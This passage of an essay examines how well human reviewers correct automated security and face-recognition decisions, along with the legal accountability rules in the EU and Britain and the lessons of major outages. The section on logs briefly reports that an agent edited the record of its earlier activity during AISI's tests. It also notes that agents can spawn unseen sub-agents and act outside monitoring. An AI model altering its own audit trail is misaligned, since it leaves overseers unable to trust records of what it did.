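In general, review reduces the number of mistakes only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*o*, where *e* is the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *o* is the share of correct decisions that she overrides. This reviewer reduces mistakes only if the software is wrong more than about 6% of the time. Even below that rate, she may be worth having if the mistakes she fixes are much more harmful than the ones she adds, and she would presumably overrule better software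 less often. But a reviewer who once helped could do more harm than good after the software improves.

### What automation leaves for people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers of automated industrial plants often automate a process because they think operators are unreliable, then leave the operators with the tasks the designers couldn't automate. Operators are usually left to monitor the system and take over when it fails.

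Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't monitor a system effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Taking over from the system is even harder, because by then something has already gone wrong, often in a way nobody planned for. If a company installed software because it makes better decisions than the staff, the staff may be unable to tell whether a particular decision is right.

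Her argument applies most directly to a human on the loop. A human in the loop can't miss a decision by daydreaming but can still approve it without reading it.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable without correcting them. An agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing out that an employee makes the final decision, then blame the employee when the algorithm gets something wrong. Rite Aid's face recognition was an example from the private sector, since staff were responsible for checking matches but had little to check them against.

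Green wants agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. Official security advice generally doesn't go that far. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on cyber defence lists overreliance and "oversight fatigue" among the risks of using AI, but a company could meet the guidance's call for human approval by adding an approval button, even if nobody uses it well. If people can't correct a system's errors, Green wants the agency to consider not using the system, so he is not advocating full automation.

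### Ten seconds per face

Human operators oversee automated face recognition at airports and borders and can override it, according to *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*. These operators have to match strangers' faces, which most people find surprisingly hard.

*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office on a working day. Students came to their desks one at a time, and a laptop showed the officer a photo of either that student or another who looked similar. The officer had ten seconds to decide whether the photo matched.

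The officers accepted 14% of the fraudulent photos and rejected 6% of the valid ones. Real impostors would probably get past officers more often, because the researchers had to pick each lookalike from a small and diverse group, and the valid photos were only a few days old. In a later test, 27 officers compared pairs of photos taken years apart. They took much longer than a group of students and were no more accurate overall.

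Length of service made no difference to accuracy. White and colleagues suggest this is because officers rarely find out whether they were right. Some people made no mistakes, though, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing would get 50%.

The office door described earlier wrongly refuses 100 staff a day and stops two impostors. If a guard with the passport officers' error rates reviewed every refusal, only six staff a day would stay locked out, but the guard would let in an impostor about every three or four days. The guard might do worse, since the software tends to refuse people whose photos are hard to match.

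Reviewers do much worse when they have to choose from a list. Software that searches a passport database returns a list of similar faces, and a person decides whether any of them is the applicant. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* found that reviewers made mistakes on about half of these lists. Passport officers who checked an average of 60 lists a day did no better than untrained students. A benchmark score for the software alone can therefore greatly overstate how well the software and reviewer work together.

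Working conditions also affect accuracy. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites studies in which accuracy fell under time pressure, and in which people got considerably worse at spotting mismatched faces during a single long session. *Face matching in a long task* found that neither enforced rest nor moving people between desks kept their accuracy up.

### Combining a person with an algorithm

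Specialists do far better than passport officers. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips and colleagues (2018) gave 20 difficult pairs of photos to several groups, including 57 forensic examiners who compare faces for a living. The examiners had up to three months and could use their usual tools. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale from certainly different people to certainly the same person.

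Accuracy was measured as the chance that a randomly chosen pair showing one person would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair showing two people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.0. The median examiner scored 0.93, the median student 0.68 and the best algorithm 0.96. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's raised the median score to 1.0, which was better than averaging two examiners' ratings.

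That result is good evidence that people and software can do better together than either alone. But the examiners in the experiment rated the photos without seeing the algorithm's answer, and a formula combined the two ratings. The examiners didn't approve or reject anything the algorithm proposed.

People who see the software's answer first seem to do worse. In five experiments reported in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2023) showed volunteers the decisions of a system that was more than 90% accurate before the volunteers made their own. The volunteers did better than people without the system but never matched the system alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs of faces that most people find easy, and they overruled many of its correct decisions. Differences in skill probably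 explain part of the contrast with Phillips and colleagues, because these volunteers weren't forensic examiners.

### Wrong advice for 167 analysts

Fewer experiments have tested security analysts. The most informative is a randomised trial that Microsoft ran on its own product, an AI agent that judges whether emails reported by employees are phishing. In the trial, described in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 outside analysts each judged 25 emails. One group saw the agent's verdict and could read its explanation, while a control group saw neither.

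The agent had judged all the emails correctly, so Bono planted two errors in each analyst's queue. The agent appeared to have judged one harmless email malicious and one malicious email harmless, with a plausible explanation for each. The table shows how often analysts gave the wrong answer.

| Agent's verdict | Wrong answers with the agent's advice | Wrong answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 12% | 18% |
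| Malicious, planted error | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, planted error | 46% | 17% |

The agent's advice did the most damage when it wrongly called an email harmless. Analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent called harmless, compared with 17% when they had no advice. But when the agent correctly called an email harmless, their false alarm rate fell from 35% to 14%.

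Bono concludes that analysts weren't rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts, because they accepted its false alarms about as often as the control group made the same mistake unaided. That is fair, but both groups got about half of those emails wrong, so review offers limited protection to an employee whose email the agent has wrongly flagged. The comparison is also imprecise, because each analyst saw only one planted false alarm.

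The trial compares analysts who have the agent with analysts who don't. To decide whether to remove people, it is more useful to compare analysts who have the agent with the agent alone. Suppose the agent flags 100 emails as malicious and 80 of them are, which is close to the accuracy Microsoft measures on large samples. At the rates in the table, analysts would correct about nine of the 20 false alarms and wrongly clear about ten of the 80 real phishing emails. The number of mistakes would stay about the same, but about half would be missed attacks instead of false alarms.

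Bono's own results agree with this. The F1 score combines precision with the share of attacks found, so an agent with 80% on both measures scores 0.80. Analysts who reviewed that agent's malicious verdicts scored 0.77, and analysts without the agent scored 0.53. As in the face experiments, the software improved people's decisions more than human review improved the software's.

This is the strongest experimental evidence here against routine approval, but it is seriously limited because the analysts were outsiders judging Microsoft employees' email from a folder of files. They couldn't phone the recipient or recognise a genuine supplier, and supporters of human approval value reviewers largely for that kind of knowledge. A finance director asked about a colleague's payment limit might do much better. Experience in the job didn't clearly help. Analysts in their first year found more of the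 malicious emails than more experienced analysts did, perhaps because junior staff handle more phishing reports.

Bono recommends letting the agent close the emails it considers harmless without review, since analysts tend to agree with it. However, analysts still caught 54% of its planted misses. If employees reported 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the agent missed 24, reviewing the 880 emails it called harmless would catch about 13 of the misses. The review would take about 26 hours at 1.8 minutes per email (the paper labels its times as seconds, but its totals make sense only in minutes) and would raise about 120 new false alarms. That is probably a poor use of analysts' time for ordinary mail, but it might be worthwhile for mail sent to people who can approve payments.

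### A bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

Reviewers can also be right without changing the outcome. On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was waiting with three friends for a ride home after football practice. He had been holding a bag of Doritos. The system, made by Omnilert, searches images from the school district's cameras for guns.

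Accounts differ on what set off the alert. The Baltimore Banner reports that an Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that the software reacted to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand. The four students sued in November 2026, and their complaint alleges that the software gave the alert a 90% confidence rating, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

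The official timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Three safety officials, one of them from the police, review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct. |
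| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

The complaint says officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The officers found no gun. No court has yet ruled on the students' allegations.

Two groups of people had checked the image before the principal acted on it. Omnilert's staff missed the error and passed the image on. The three officials then correctly overruled the software within two minutes. They had the information, skill and formal authority to do so.

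The failure occurred during the handover. The alert had gone to 15 people, ten of them in the police department. Under the district's procedure, only the safety office decides how to respond, and everyone else receives the alert for information. But cancelling an alert didn't withdraw the original text message. The principal opened the link in that message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook the separate cancellation message. The principal told investigators that she noticed that message only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

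The officers who responded could have been the last to catch the error, but the students claim that the officers had the picture of Allen and didn't look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*.

The inspector general recommended twice-yearly training, a review of how many people receive alerts, and use of Omnilert's app instead of text messages. Better software design might do more than training. When someone cancels an alert, the software could replace the image with a notice that the case is closed, and a police dispatcher could check the alert's status before sending anyone. A SOC needs the same protection, so that an analyst working from an old copy of an alert can't disable the payroll clerk's account after a colleague has cleared it.

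Kenwood is a poor argument for removing reviewers, because if the software had called the police itself, officers would have come in response to the first alert. The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. In their lawsuit, the students treat the rest as false positives, although some could have shown real guns that posed no threat.

Human review also doesn't help when the software raises no alert. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot another student dead in the cafeteria and then killed himself. The school had an Omnilert system, but reviewers had no alert to check because the gun wasn't visible to the cameras running the detection software, as Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports.

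### Giving reviewers a better chance

Supporters of human approval can reply that many of these reviewers worked under poor conditions, which organisations could improve. Four of their proposals differ a lot in how well researchers have tested them.

An organisation could send people fewer and better-chosen cases. Bono estimates that analysts who reviewed only the emails the agent flagged would find 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute as analysts without the agent, or about three times as many if the agent were less accurate and malicious email more common. Most of the gain comes from sorting the queue. But he based the estimate on the results of analysts who judged all 25 emails, so the trial didn't test a shorter queue directly. The estimate is also more about speed than reviewers' errors.

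A shorter queue might also reduce errors, because people often miss things they seldom see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. The study used artificial images in a laboratory, so the effect on security alerts could be different. But it suggests that Bono's trial, in which a fifth of the emails were malicious, may overstate how well analysts catch threats when nearly all their alerts are false.

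Reviewers could also see the evidence before the machine's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide first reduced their over-reliance on AI. It also reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task from scratch. The result from Phillips and colleagues also favours independent judgement. The evidence for this proposal is fairly good, though it comes from outside security operations. But analysts would have to investigate each case themselves, which loses much of the time the software saves. A company might reserve the method for its most serious actions, such as disconnecting a production server.

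Planted test cases are a third option. Airports already insert fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tell screeners afterwards whether they caught them. A SOC could do the same with false recommendations, which would give analysts the feedback that passport officers lack. Bono's trial shows that planted errors can measure how well analysts check an AI, but it seems to be an open question whether regular tests would make them better at checking. White and colleagues report that training with feedback improves face matching only modestly, and they expect a bigger benefit from choosing staff who are good at it. Planted cases could identify the analysts who are good at checking. The organisation would need to ensure that approving a planted case doesn't lock out a real employee.

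Many organisations could most easily start with override rates, since their software probably records them already. But it is hard to judge the quality of review from an override rate alone. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. An analyst who overrides exactly those 50 has an override rate of 5%. So does an analyst who overrides 50 at random, which catches two or three errors and blocks 47 or 48 correct actions. At Kenwood's district, a reviewer who cancelled every alert without looking would have been right more than 99% of the time. The rate becomes useful only when the organisation later finds out which recommendations were wrong.

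### How often reviewers are wrong

Whether to act at once or ask a person depends on how often reviewers approve false alerts and how often they reject real ones. The closest available figures for security analysts are Bono's, 54% and 12% respectively. If these replaced the invented values in the earlier production-server example, asking would save only about $32,000 per alert compared with immediate isolation, and immediate isolation would be cheaper if analysts approved more than 58% of false alerts. The 54% figure comes from 56 analysts who each saw one planted false alarm, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 66%, a range that includes the 58% threshold.

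That range is too wide to settle the question even for phishing emails, and deciding whether to isolate a server differs from judging an email in ways that could raise or lower both rates. The reviewer may know the company well and be able to phone people, but she may also be half asleep and under pressure to answer within minutes. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* observes that designers of human-in-the-loop systems often assume that showing analysts a model's output or explanation is enough. The passport and phishing experiments give good reason to doubt this assumption.

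An organisation can estimate how often its own reviewers catch errors by planting false recommendations. If it planted 50 over a year, about one a week, and its analysts caught 40, their true catch rate would probably be between 67% and 89%. It would also need to check a sample of the recommendations they rejected, because analysts who reject everything would catch every planted error.

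## Who answers for an automated decision

Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial missed about half of the agent's errors. Many people would still want a human to approve the agent's decisions, because a named person could then be held accountable for them. But accountability can mean explaining what happened, compensating the people harmed, or giving someone the duty and power to prevent a repeat.

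Suppose software mistakes a payroll clerk's hotel login for an attack and disables her account on the last day of the month, so 300 colleagues get their wages late. The company could explain to the clerk what evidence led to the lockout and compensate her colleagues for their overdraft charges. To prevent a repeat, somebody would also have to change the rule that flagged her login, and the company could fail to do that even if it paid every charge.

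Removing the human approver greatly changes how investigators can explain a decision. They can ask an analyst why she approved a lockout, though her answer may be partly a guess. Without an approver, they depend on what the software recorded. Compensation changes less, because the company would normally pay in either case, but a claimant who has to prove carelessness may struggle if no employee took part in the decision. Preventing repeated mistakes could become easier, since one change to a rule corrects every future case, but only if someone is responsible for changing it.

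### Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone and that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

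Much security work falls outside Article 22. Isolating a server isn't a decision about a person. Locking a clerk out of her mailbox for ten minutes probably isn't significant enough to be covered, but ending a courier's access to work almost certainly is.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German credit agency SCHUFA had scored how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender turned her down after receiving the score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. If the court had agreed, a company might have avoided the rule on automated decisions by buying scores from someone else. The woman might also have got an explanation from neither company, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything.

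The same reasoning probably covers a security vendor that gives a courier's login a fraud score of 92 out of 100, if the delivery company blocks nearly everyone who scores above 90. The court didn't say how often a company has to depart from the vendor's scores before the decision counts as the company's own.

In February 2025, the court ruled on what a proper explanation contains. An Austrian mobile operator had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the software actually applied to their data. A complex formula isn't enough, but telling the person how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court,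 which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

A delivery company could meet this requirement by telling a courier that the software would have accepted a better-lit photo of him. Explaining a fraud block is harder, because the details that help an honest courier contest the block could also help a thief avoid one next time.

### An amendment that isn't law yet

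In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. An early text from the Council, which represents the member states, seemed to drop the change, and *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed this. A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions but clarified that the contract exception lets software make a decision alone even if a human could also have made it. Under the draft, an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive.

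Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, notes that this clarification appears only in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but isn't binding as an article is. His research centre had argued for several of the Commission's looser rules, so he is not a neutral source.

The May draft would also make it easier to use face or fingerprint checks at a door, but only for one-to-one verification and only if the employee alone controls her biometric data or the means of checking it. An encrypted face record on her phone might qualify. Under the draft, organisations should still prefer methods without biometrics where possible.

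The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks on the final law can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The original Article 22 therefore still applied in December 2026.

### Uber's risk team

Article 22 covers only decisions that software makes alone, so a company can avoid it by having a person take part. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered how much that person has to do.

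Uber had removed drivers in Britain and Portugal from its app for alleged fraud. It said that employees on its risk team had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown the employees' involvement to be much more than symbolic. Nobody had spoken to the drivers in person, and Uber hadn't made clear what the employees were qualified to judge.

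Under the ruling, human approval without real review offers a company little legal protection when a driver challenges a decision. Companies also have a reason to test their reviewers. If a company plants false recommendations and its reviewers catch 80% of them, it has much better evidence of real involvement than a list of signatures. The court didn't set a required catch rate, though, and a reviewer can be thoroughly involved in a decision and still get it wrong.

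### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, in force since February 2026, generally allow software to make significant decisions alone if the organisation tells the people affected about the decisions and lets those people respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, which is close to the Amsterdam court's test.

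The stricter approach still applies to sensitive data, including biometrics that identify someone. A British delivery company therefore has more freedom to suspend a courier automatically for suspicious login locations than for failing a face check. To suspend a courier automatically over a face check, it would generally need the courier's explicit consent or a narrow legal justification based on substantial public interest.

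For most other decisions, British law now restricts automation less in advance and instead guarantees people a hearing afterwards. This helps a payroll clerk more than a tenant locked out overnight, because the hearing comes too late to spare the tenant that night outside.

### Two people for a watchlist, nobody for a door

The EU's AI Act sets duties for particular uses of AI. Its strictest rule on human approval covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a database without their active involvement, usually at a distance. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

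The passport officers tested in Sydney accepted 14% of photos that showed someone else. If two such officers judged each match independently, about 2% of the wrong matches would get past both. The real figure would be higher, because a close resemblance tends to fool both officers. But at Rite Aid, where alerts matched people who looked nothing alike, two attentive reviewers could have stopped many false accusations.

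The AI Act leaves one-to-one verification out of this category, so software can match a clerk to a badge and open the office door without anyone confirming the match. The Act is also lenient on cybersecurity. AI that serves as a safety component of an electricity grid is high-risk, which brings duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. But a recital says that components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. An agent that disconnects a substation because of a suspected intrusion may therefore avoid duties that would apply to one that disconnects it because of a fault.

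These categories depend more on a system's purpose than on the harm it can do. A courier's selfie check is one-to-one verification, but he can lose his income if he fails it. Software that decides to dismiss him could still be high-risk under the Act's separate entry on employment, even if the face check it relies on isn't.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Barczentewicz reports that the EU postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as remote biometric identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU adopted the postponement in June 2026, shortly before the duties for listed uses were due to begin.

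### Directors and manufacturers

The EU's NIS2 directive makes management bodies responsible for cybersecurity, mainly at medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. They must approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures, oversee how staff carry them out and take training, and national law must allow authorities to hold them liable for breaches. In serious cases at the most important organisations, authorities can seek to temporarily ban a chief executive from exercising managerial functions.

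NIS2 doesn't require a person to approve each containment action. A board could lawfully let software isolate laptops overnight, but it couldn't defend itself by saying that the security team was responsible for the software. The directive is mostly about prevention and gives no compensation to a customer who is locked out.

The new Product Liability Directive lets someone injured by a defective product claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that come onto the EU market after 9 December 2026. The injured person still has to show a defect and a link to the injury, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract, and it remains responsible for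 defects that its later updates introduce.

Few mistaken lockouts would qualify for compensation under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover lost earnings unless they result from one of these, and companies can't claim at all. The GDPR covers more kinds of loss, but only if the organisation broke the regulation, and a mistaken lockout doesn't necessarily break it.

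| Who loses out in the EU | Most promising claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A courier who loses four days' pay | GDPR compensation from the delivery company | Showing that it broke the law, not only that it made a mistake |
| A tenant who falls ill after a night outside | Product liability claim against the lock's manufacturer | Showing that the lock was defective and caused the illness |
| A company whose server goes offline for a day | Contract claim against the security vendor | The contract's limit on damages |

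### Delta's $500 million

Contractual limits on liability can matter more than any of these laws when the victim is a business. Delta Air Lines says that CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024 cost it about $500 million. An AI's judgement didn't cause that failure, but a company harmed by a vendor's AI agent would probably face similar contractual limits.

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024, according to CrowdStrike's legal disclosure *Commitments and Contingencies*. CrowdStrike's lawyer had already told Delta that the companies' contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions. Even $9 million would be less than 2% of what Delta says it lost.

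Delta therefore needs a claim that gets around the cap. It accuses CrowdStrike of gross negligence, severe carelessness that Georgia courts generally don't let a contract excuse. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta argues that CrowdStrike released the update without even minimal testing and without trying it on a few customers first. Delta also alleges computer trespass, saying it never consented to the update. CrowdStrike replies that its subscription agreement authorised it to update Delta's systems, ch-aviation reports. CrowdStrike also blames Delta's slow recovery on Delta's outdated technology and refusal of help.

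In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence by CrowdStrike, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Accounts of the rest of her ruling differ. ch-aviation reports that all of Delta's claims went ahead except two it had withdrawn, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* describes a much narrower case in which the contract would probably still cap damages. The ruling decided only whether Delta could proceed, a standard that is easy to meet in Georgia.

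The lawsuit was still in progress in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*, and neither side appears to have announced a settlement or final judgment since. So more than two years after the outage, it is still unclear whether the courts will uphold the cap.

Passengers have had less success in court. In June 2025, a federal judge dismissed their claims against CrowdStrike because American law bars state-law claims related to airline services, even when the defendant isn't an airline. The passengers appealed. United Airlines' insurance coverage is also in dispute. *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (Romero, 2026) reports that one of United's insurers wants a court to declare that it owes nothing for the outage. The insurer argues that third parties have already compensated United in full,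 according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

Even with a cap this low, a vendor can have a strong incentive to test its updates, because an outage can hurt its share price. Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) notes that CrowdStrike's shares fell 32% in the 11 days after the outage, which erased $25 billion of market value. That is 50 times Delta's claimed loss. The fall may have encouraged prevention, but it did not compensate Delta or its passengers. Investors were also reacting to a failure that made news around the world, and a vendor whose software wrongly locks out a few people at each of a thousand companies might never face that pressure.

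Before signing, a buyer can ask for a higher liability cap for losses from false containment, or for the right to test updates on a few machines first. A large airline is much more likely to get such terms than a small company.

### The person nearest the machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the confusing situation that followed. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had shaped their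 task.

The case of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in the United States in 2018 partly fits the pattern. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber's safety culture. She had failed at her job, but the job was long, uneventful monitoring, which people do badly, as Bainbridge had warned 35 years earlier.

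Security analysts could be blamed for containments they had little time to review. An analyst who approves 240 containments in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each. If one of them takes a hospital's booking system offline, the record will show her name on the approval, but it may not include the director who decided that one analyst could handle 240.

Supporters of human approval can reply that removing the approver's name weakens accountability. The vendor would blame the customer's settings, the security team would blame the vendor, and managers would say they had relied on both. A person who expects to defend a decision, and could lose their job over it, has a reason to check it that a program lacks. The NCSC's Dave Chismon similarly wants a person to answer for each defensive action.

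This is a good argument for naming somebody, but not necessarily the approver. A company could name the manager who allowed the software to disable accounts and who can withdraw that permission. She has more power than the analyst to prevent a repeat, because she can change the threshold, hire more staff or replace the product. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for AI agents in their policies. Such a policy can settle who is responsible inside the company, but it can't take away an outsider's right to sue.

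The drawback of holding the manager responsible is that she may answer for dozens of rules and never see the case that goes wrong. For rare and drastic actions, such as shutting down a production server, a named approver can still help if they have the time and evidence to decide and can refuse without harming their career. For the other 239 containments in a shift, naming the owner of the rule seems fairer and more useful.

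### What a log can prove

Some supporters of automation argue that machines are easier to hold to account than people because machines keep records. This is plausible for the office door, where an investigator can rerun the comparison and should get the same score if the company has kept the camera image, the stored record, the threshold and the software version. A guard who waved in a stranger three months ago may not remember doing it.

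It is much less plausible for agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance warns that when several agents contribute to a mistake, fragmented logs and opaque reasoning can hide its cause. Agents may also start extra tasks or create other agents that operators can't see, and their tools may act outside the monitoring system. Recording everything only partly solves this, because long chains of reasoning produce huge, repetitive logs in which the important step is hard to find.

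A log can also be misleading, because an intruder who takes over a trusted agent acts under its identity and leaves entries that look legitimate. The agencies recommend a unified audit log that covers all exchanges between agents and that no agent can write to. This restriction matters because an agent may alter the record of what it did, as one did during AISI's tests when it edited its earlier activity.

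The agencies also warn that an agent may act differently when it receives the same prompt twice. The model's output is partly random, and the surrounding information may have changed. An investigator therefore can't rerun the case to confirm why an agent disabled the clerk's account.

But she could run it 100 times. If the agent disables the account in 30 of those runs, the true rate is probably between about 21% and 40%. That doesn't explain what happened that night, but it shows that the lockout wasn't a rare event and that the company should change something. Nobody can repeat the test on an analyst, who would remember the case, so in this respect even an unpredictable agent is easier to investigate than a person.

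The test works only if the company has kept everything the agent saw and can still use the same version of the model. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) lists prompts, model versions, permissions and messages between agents among the evidence that may matter when an AI system exceeds its limits. It warns that the organisation that developed or deployed the system may be liable, as well as the one whose data was exposed. That could lead a company to keep fewer records, but in an EU product liability case, a manufacturer that fails to disclose evidence a court has ordered risks a presumption that its product was defective.

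A complete log can prevent a repeat failure only if someone has to read it and can act on it. Rite Aid's own records could have alerted it to its worst watchlist photo. Regulators may also learn of fewer failures. The Council wants companies to report a personal data breach only if it is likely to pose a high risk to people, and to have 96 hours to do so instead of the current 72, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Under the Council's May draft, companies would still have to document the breaches they don't report, but a regulator would see those records only if it asked for them.

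## What happens when everyone depends on the automated system

If a company has laid off its guards and junior analysts because software does their work, a software failure may leave nobody able to open the door or investigate an alert. Having a manager who answers for the software doesn't help much during an outage.

Organisations can depend on automated security in four ways. They may rely on a single system, such as the one that reads their badges. They may share a supplier with thousands of others, so they could all lose protection at the same time. They may build their security on an AI model that its developer can withdraw. And their staff may lose skills they no longer practise.

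Four large outages show what happens when people depend on single systems and shared suppliers. The faults were in ordinary commands, files and code, not in an AI's judgement, but they spread through the kind of automatic controls that an autonomous security system would also use.

### Facebook locks itself out

On 4 October 2021, Facebook disappeared from the internet, along with Instagram and WhatsApp. Facebook (2021) explains how it happened.

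1. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command to check the spare capacity of the network that links Facebook's data centres. The command disconnected all of them. An automatic audit tool should have blocked it, but the tool had a bug.
2. Facebook's address servers, which tell browsers where to find facebook.com, stop advertising themselves when they can't reach a data centre. This is a sensible rule when one location has a bad connection. Now every location lost contact at once, so they all withdrew, though the servers themselves still worked.
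3. Engineers couldn't connect to the data centres remotely, and many of their repair tools had stopped working too. Facebook sent people to the sites, where the physical security that keeps intruders out also slowed down the engineers.
4. After reconnecting the network, staff brought services back gradually, because a sudden surge in power use and traffic could have caused new crashes.

ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, estimates that Facebook's October 2021 outage lasted more than seven hours, while other estimates are closer to six. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that employees also couldn't get into their offices because their digital badges had stopped working.

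Facebook considers better everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That may be right for the data centres, but it is harder to see why a fault in the network that serves the company's apps should also stop office doors from opening for employees.

### Twenty-one fields and 20 values

CrowdStrike's security software checks computers for suspicious behaviour using rules the company can update within minutes. In February 2024, it introduced a new type of rule with 21 fields, but the program that read the rules supplied only 20 values to compare them with. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), tests missed the mismatch because every test rule accepted anything in the 21st field, as did the first rules customers received.

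On 19 July, a new rule required a particular value in the 21st field. The program tried to read that value, went past the end of its list and crashed Windows. An automatic validator had approved the rule because it was also designed for 21 values.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had affected about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services.

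Withdrawing the update didn't repair machines that had already crashed. GeekWire reported that CrowdStrike's fix involved starting a computer in safe mode and deleting the faulty file. At 15 minutes per machine, repairing 8.5 million machines would take one person more than 1,000 years of full-time work, though scripts sped up some repairs. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the update. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete by then.

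CrowdStrike says these rules are separate from its AI models, but the failure still bears on the argument that defenders need to act at machine speed. Customers could protect themselves from a bad release of the main program by staying one or two versions behind. The rule updates bypassed that precaution so that CrowdStrike could respond quickly to new threats, and computers crashed even at companies that had stayed behind.

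### Blank fields at Google

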